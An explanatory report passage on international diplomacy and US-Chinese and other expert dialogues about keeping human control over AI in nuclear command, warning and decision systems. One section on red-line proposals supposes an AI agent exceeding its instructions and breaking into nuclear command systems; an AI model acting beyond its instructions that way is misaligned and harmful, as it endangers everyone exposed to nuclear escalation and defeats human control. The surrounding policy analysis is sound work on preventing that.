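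In November 2025 the United States asked countries that propose nuclear resolutions every year to do so every two or three years instead, especially if the wording seldom changes. For a resolution on AI, a longer interval would have a drawback, because the technology could change a great deal between votes. But a yearly vote on the same text, with the same states opposed, would not help much either.

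### The ban treaty conference

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since January 2021, bans the weapons outright for the states that join it. Its members held their first review conference at the UN in New York in the week before 5 December 2026. Besides the 75 states that have ratified the treaty, 26 that have only signed it took part and another 46 observed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

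In their declaration of 4 December, the members warned that AI and other new technologies in nuclear command and "early warning systems" could raise the risks of nuclear weapons. By naming early warning, they removed one ambiguity in resolution 80/23. They called on all nuclear-armed states, not just the five that the NPT recognises, to ensure human control.

Mexico had argued for such a call a few days earlier, at a forum campaigners held before the conference. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, said fast AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. He added that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complex machines as well as the intentions of other states. But he accepted that AI might process data faster and identify threats more accurately,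 the kind of benefit that Britain, France and the United States had found missing from Mexico's resolution.

The treaty binds only its members, none of which has nuclear weapons, so the call for human control depends on political pressure. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had already influenced nuclear-armed states. She pointed to a new British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a French law that expanded compensation for victims of French tests. Even if the conference contributed to those decisions, they are weak evidence of what it can achieve on AI, because a government can compensate victims without telling its rivals how its warning system works.

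## What expert dialogues have achieved

American and Chinese experts began discussing military AI in October 2019, more than four years before their governments held official talks on AI. By April 2024 the experts had agreed that people must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven months later Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed nearly the same principle in Lima, but there is no public evidence that the experts' agreement led to the presidents' agreement. The best-documented case of outside advice changing nuclear policy involved only Americans. A US commission recommended a pledge of human control in 2021, and someone who had worked for the commission then proposed the idea inside the White House.

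### What unofficial talks can do

Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1. Track 2 talks involve only people outside government, many of them former officials or retired officers. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and outsiders together.

An academic can suggest a compromise without committing anyone, whereas the other side may treat the same suggestion from an official as an offer. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the US-Chinese dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what such talks produce, and can adopt some of the ideas or none. According to Edelman, officials also lack the time to hold 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question, so they rely on outsiders to do it.

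Unofficial talks can include companies too. Edelman pointed out that "intergovernmental" meetings generally leave out companies and civil society, although AI came mainly from the private sector. Governments built nuclear weapons and could negotiate about them without inviting a manufacturer, but they know less about how the most advanced AI models fail.

The privacy that makes these talks useful also makes their results hard to measure. An official who borrows an idea has little reason to say where it came from, especially if a rival's experts helped to write it. Several groups also often recommend the same thing at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced a decision. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that progress is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden steps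 forward. That may be true, but on that view even a long run of fruitless meetings would not count as evidence of failure.

### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The best-documented of these dialogues is between Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings proposed it after a conference in Beijing in July 2019, and the first round took place that October. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two teams had met 14 times by June 2026. They meet in third countries, but met online during the pandemic. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for the work.

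In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), members of the American and Chinese sides described their methods. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's former policy chief, was leading the American team at the time. His colleagues included Jacquelyn Schneider, who helped test language models in simulated crises in 2024. The Chinese members included Xiao Qian and Dong Ting of Tsinghua and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist from Shanghai.

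In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, said they did this because a country that believes the other side doesn't understand the dangers expects it to rush, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. Meserole thinks the memos helped to answer people who wanted to field military AI before it was ready. He gave no example of a programme that either government slowed down.

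The teams also played through imaginary crises. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell whether the accident had happened to China or the United States, which made it easier to discuss what both would want to avoid. Even the first scenarios included AI and nuclear use. When the teams later met in person, they put Americans and Chinese on the same side of a game. They also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that each team's choices showed which dangers its country worried about most.

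Their main publication is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which they extended in March 2025 and January 2026. It consists of two glossaries side by side, one by each team. For the first terms they discussed, such as "autonomy and automation", the teams compared definitions their own governments had published and did not try to write a common one. The glossary therefore shows where the two countries differ but does not resolve the differences. Dong said the group had treated "meaningful human control" the same way, by mapping how each country's technology and security culture shape its understanding of the phrase.

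The teams did reach a common understanding that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" and be responsible for it, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published weeks before the first official talks in May 2024. Because that understanding covers only the final decision, it does not extend to the use of AI in warning or advice.

The experts may not agree on how much control the principle requires. Melanie Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* compared ways for the two governments to decide which causes of an AI-related military crisis to tackle first. In a published reply, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wrote that nuclear command and control must have a human either in the loop or on the loop. His wording is looser than the American pledge, which is for a human in the loop. Sun also warned that a person's role is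 often reduced to formal approval, so he probably did not mean to defend weak oversight. Still, both sides could accept the same sentence and understand it differently.

### Red lines, a definition and a hotline

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, two members of the dialogue published more specific proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. They were Sisson, a Brookings senior fellow, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai.

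Both were worried about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. An AI agent might break into such a system because it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or had been hacked. The country under attack could have minutes to work out whether its rival had ordered the intrusion. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes what each of them recommended:

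- Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang wants explicit red lines that stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.
- Jiang wants the two countries to share a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.
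- Jiang also wants a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

Sisson's rule would still allow a person to order an attack on nuclear command systems. It would make accidents less likely, but a government that found an intruder in its warning network would be alarmed whether a person or an AI had started the attack. In his reply to Sisson's essay, Kahl proposed a stricter rule under which neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. Both rules would be hard to verify. Kahl pointed out that the same AI software can be used in civilian and military networks, and that outsiders can hardly tell which military platforms contain it.

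Jiang's shared definition would go further than the glossary, which by design keeps the two countries' definitions separate. He would need to persuade some of his own colleagues that the time is right. Sun wrote in the Tsinghua collection that, on military matters, the two governments should deepen the principles they already share instead of rushing into substantive talks. He also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants experts to break the decision process into steps and look for red lines both countries could accept. Each state would then have to specify which steps it means by "control".

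The hotline is for cases in which machines react to each other. One country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone finds out what happened.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that existing military hotlines work well enough. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days or longer. A new line would have the same problem unless Chinese officers could use it without waiting for that decision. Kahl's essay suggests standard procedures for reporting the unintended effects of an AI system, and codes or phrases to prove that a message is not an AI-generated fake. If leaders approved some messages in advance, an officer might send one within minutes, though it would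 include little about the cause of the incident.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Other expert meetings

Americans and Chinese outside the Brookings-Tsinghua teams also discuss these questions. In May 2024, the month of the first official talks, experts from the two countries held a closed Track 2 meeting in Thailand. Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, took part and told DefenseScoop (2024) that subjects such as autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command were serious enough to justify unofficial talks. The participants asked the publication to hold its story until the meeting was over, to "protect the process".

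In earlier talks, American and Chinese experts warned that a cyberattack could damage nuclear command systems and cause a miscalculation, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace helped publish a joint report on the subject. But Jiang (2026) wrote in May that the points they raised "were not reflected" in what the two governments did. By September, he had returned to the same danger with more specific proposals.

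Europeans have a separate channel to China. Tsinghua and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva-based mediation organisation, held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025. They published the results in April 2026 as *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Tsinghua CISS). The meetings dealt with AI and international security in general, of which nuclear weapons are only one part. They could be useful for nuclear policy because they include Europeans, and Britain and France have nuclear weapons but no place in the US-Chinese talks.

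SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, studied the positions of all nine nuclear-armed states. With money from the German foreign ministry, it held workshops and consulted experts and officials about AI and nuclear weapons. In October 2025, Su and colleagues described the same deadlock that the Americans and Chinese had reached, in which states broadly agree on human control but not on what it covers. The researchers recommend small goals that states could achieve soon, and suggest pursuing them through the summits on responsible military AI and an existing disarmament initiative that includes states with and without nuclear weapons.

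In the summer of 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, brought a larger and more varied group to Geneva for a conference on AI, security and ethics. Edelman and Xiao appeared on stage together to explain their dialogue. Edelman heard participants call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. He saw the appeal but doubted that an international organisation could keep up with a technology that already moves too fast for national governments. Smaller countries also told the conference that they wanted a say in the rules, which a dialogue between two superpowers does not give them.

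### The Nobel laureates' appeals

Nobel laureates have tried to influence governments through public pressure. They issued warnings about nuclear weapons from Mainau, Germany, in 1955 and 2024. The physicists Brian Schmidt and David Gross then proposed a larger meeting, which took place at the University of Chicago on 14–16 July 2025. According to a note in the text of the Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025), about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts took part. UChicago News reported that a group including 13 laureates and 40 experts issued the final appeal, which contained 13 calls to action.

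Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has worked on nuclear risks since the Cold War, helped to host an event in Chicago that covered AI among other subjects. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) describes the event's off-the-record panels. In one on AI in nuclear command, participants called for stronger human control, more time for leaders to decide and two-person rules like the one in the Minuteman bunkers.

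The next assembly, on 14–16 July 2026, was devoted to AI and nuclear war. The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, and participants signed the final declaration on Rome's Capitoline Hill, according to CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026). Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reported that more than 200 people took part, including 30 laureates and prize-winning organisations. The signers included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and Denis Mukwege, a Congolese doctor.

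The assembly included people nuclear negotiators seldom meet. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) lists representatives and workers from the AI industry alongside religious leaders and nuclear specialists. Jason Pruet of OpenAI sat on the panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems, with Kimball and Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment.

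The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), treats AI and nuclear weapons as dangers that make each other worse. It has two main demands. One is the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, which IPPNW, an international federation of doctors and the physicists' fellow organiser, put first in its statement *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The other is an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, as Clarke reported in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026).

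A treaty would bind the states that joined it, unlike the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. But negotiators would first have to decide what counts as reckless. The word leaves room for uses experts consider safe, such as software that looks for faulty sensors, but it could also let every government call its own uses careful. Kimball's firebreaks, which he presented at the same meeting, would be easier to write into a treaty.

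Linking the two demands may have broadened support among campaigners, but it makes it harder to persuade nuclear-armed states, which are modernising their arsenals, to accept the treaty. No nuclear-armed government is known to have answered the appeal, and in September Kimball still saw no sustained talks on human control among the nuclear-weapon states. Members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control in December, but Mexico and others were already pressing for that before the assembly met.

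### Influence or coincidence

An expert proposal that comes before a government decision may not have influenced it. Better evidence of influence would be an official who credits the experts, a person who carried the idea into government, or unusual wording that appears in both the proposal and the decision.

| Expert advice | What governments did later | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| US commission, 2021: affirm that only people can authorise nuclear use | US pledge of October 2022 | A former member of its staff says he proposed the pledge at the White House |
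| US commission, 2021: seek the same commitment from rivals | US-China sentence of November 2024 | A former official confirms that the United States asked China, but China's reasons are unknown |
| Brookings and Tsinghua teams, by April 2024: people control the final decision | US-China sentence of November 2024 | Similar wording and an earlier date |
| Several experts: create a channel for AI incidents | US-China channel announced in September 2026 | An earlier date |

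Congress set up the commission in the first row, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), to advise on AI and defence. The commission also held that a person can and should be accountable for the development, testing and use of any autonomous weapon. Its nuclear recommendation has a clear route into policy through Chris McGuire, the former staff member in the table. He remembers Pentagon officials being puzzled, which suggests that they were not about to make such a pledge anyway, although this is his own account of his own success.

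The commission cannot take credit for all the pledges of 2022. Britain published its promise of human political control in June, before the American review came out, and there is no evidence that the commission inspired it. The commission had asked only that people authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so the wider promise, which covers the steps that inform and carry out a decision, must have had another source.

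Pranay Vaddi's account of the long American effort to get the Lima sentence suggests that the United States did not need the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue to give it the idea. When the American experts agreed that people must control the final decision, they were repeating a promise their government had already made. Kahl was in charge of Pentagon policy when the government made it, so he could have brought the principle into the dialogue from government.

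The dialogue is more likely to have mattered in Beijing. Chinese experts accepted the principle months before their president did. They may have reassured officials that it was harmless, though no Chinese official has publicly said that they did.

Participants have made different claims about the dialogue's influence. Kahl said in January 2025 that they were proud the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the experts had agreed. This implies that the experts agreed first, but not that they influenced the presidents. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary with the progress. That seems unlikely, because the glossary came out less than three months before the Lima meeting and the Lima sentence defines none of its terms.

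Experts can also agree while their governments still disagree. In July 2024, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) reported "no signs of converging" between the two countries on military AI, despite official and Track 2 talks. The Lima sentence four months later showed that this was too pessimistic about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the article is still right that the governments have not agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command systems.

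The case for expert influence on the 2026 incident channel is weaker. Jiang proposed a hotline only weeks before the White House announced the channel, and officials had been preparing AI talks since at least July. He also asked for a military line, while the announcement describes a channel between governments for AI incidents. Others had made similar suggestions earlier. Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on an existing US-Chinese forum for military safety at sea. Any of them could have influenced an official, but governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and an official could easily have thought of one for AI without help.

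Advice can also look successful because a government was already moving in that direction. On 4 May 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged Trump to join China in reaffirming human control of nuclear weapons and to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, but CNAS had already noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was suggesting AI might be on the agenda. There is no public sign of working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations, which were the more distinctive part of its advice.

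### Who takes part and what they know

Kahl describes the "consistent teams" of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue as a strength. People who have known each other for years are more willing to admit what worries them, and Meserole thinks the friendships formed before the pandemic helped the dialogue survive when it moved online. But members of a stable group can come to agree with each other while their governments still disagree. Xiao replies that the Chinese side draws on more than 20 experts, not all of whom attend each round. New members join, as Dong did in 2023 to work on the glossary, but most of the public statements still come from the same few people.

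Some of the Chinese experts are close to the state. Tsinghua is a public university, and a former vice foreign minister chaired its centre when the dialogue began. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao's complaints about American export controls and about treating AI as a contest resemble those of the Chinese government. It would be unwise to treat these experts' agreement as independent evidence of what China's armed forces do. Their closeness to officials is also useful, because experts can carry messages only if officials listen to them. The American side also includes former officials, such as Kahl, Edelman and Hass, but they can criticise their government more freely than the Chinese experts can. Hass called the Biden administration's 2024 talks with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

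Those talks took place after nine rounds of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. If unofficial talks are meant partly to prepare for official ones, the dialogue had not done enough by then to give the governments a common agenda.

Russia is largely missing from the expert dialogues. The best-documented ones are between Americans and Chinese. No Russian institution is among the listed organisers of the Chicago assembly, and no one from a Russian institution spoke on the 2026 assembly's panel about nuclear weapon systems. This is a serious gap, because Russia has one of the two largest arsenals, keeps missiles ready to launch and inherited Perimeter.

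Meserole defends a two-country format by arguing that nuclear rules have tended to begin between two rivals and spread from there. Sun likewise wants China and the United States to persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle, but the principle has not spread that way so far. Russia has its own wording on human involvement and voted against the UN resolution that quotes the Lima sentence. Experts who wanted to reach the Russian government would probably have to talk to Russians directly.

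Participants in these dialogues cannot inspect classified systems. Edelman concedes that a Track 2 dialogue can never claim better access than officials have, but hopes that it can offer better ideas. Much of the work, such as writing a definition or finding out in a game that a hotline message would arrive too late, can be done without knowing how a real warning computer works. But the participants cannot tell whether either country's computers already break the rule they are proposing. Kahl suggests that the governments exchange their principles for testing military AI and the way they document it, without handing over code. Officials would have to make that exchange themselves, and the experts could at most help them decide what to ask for.
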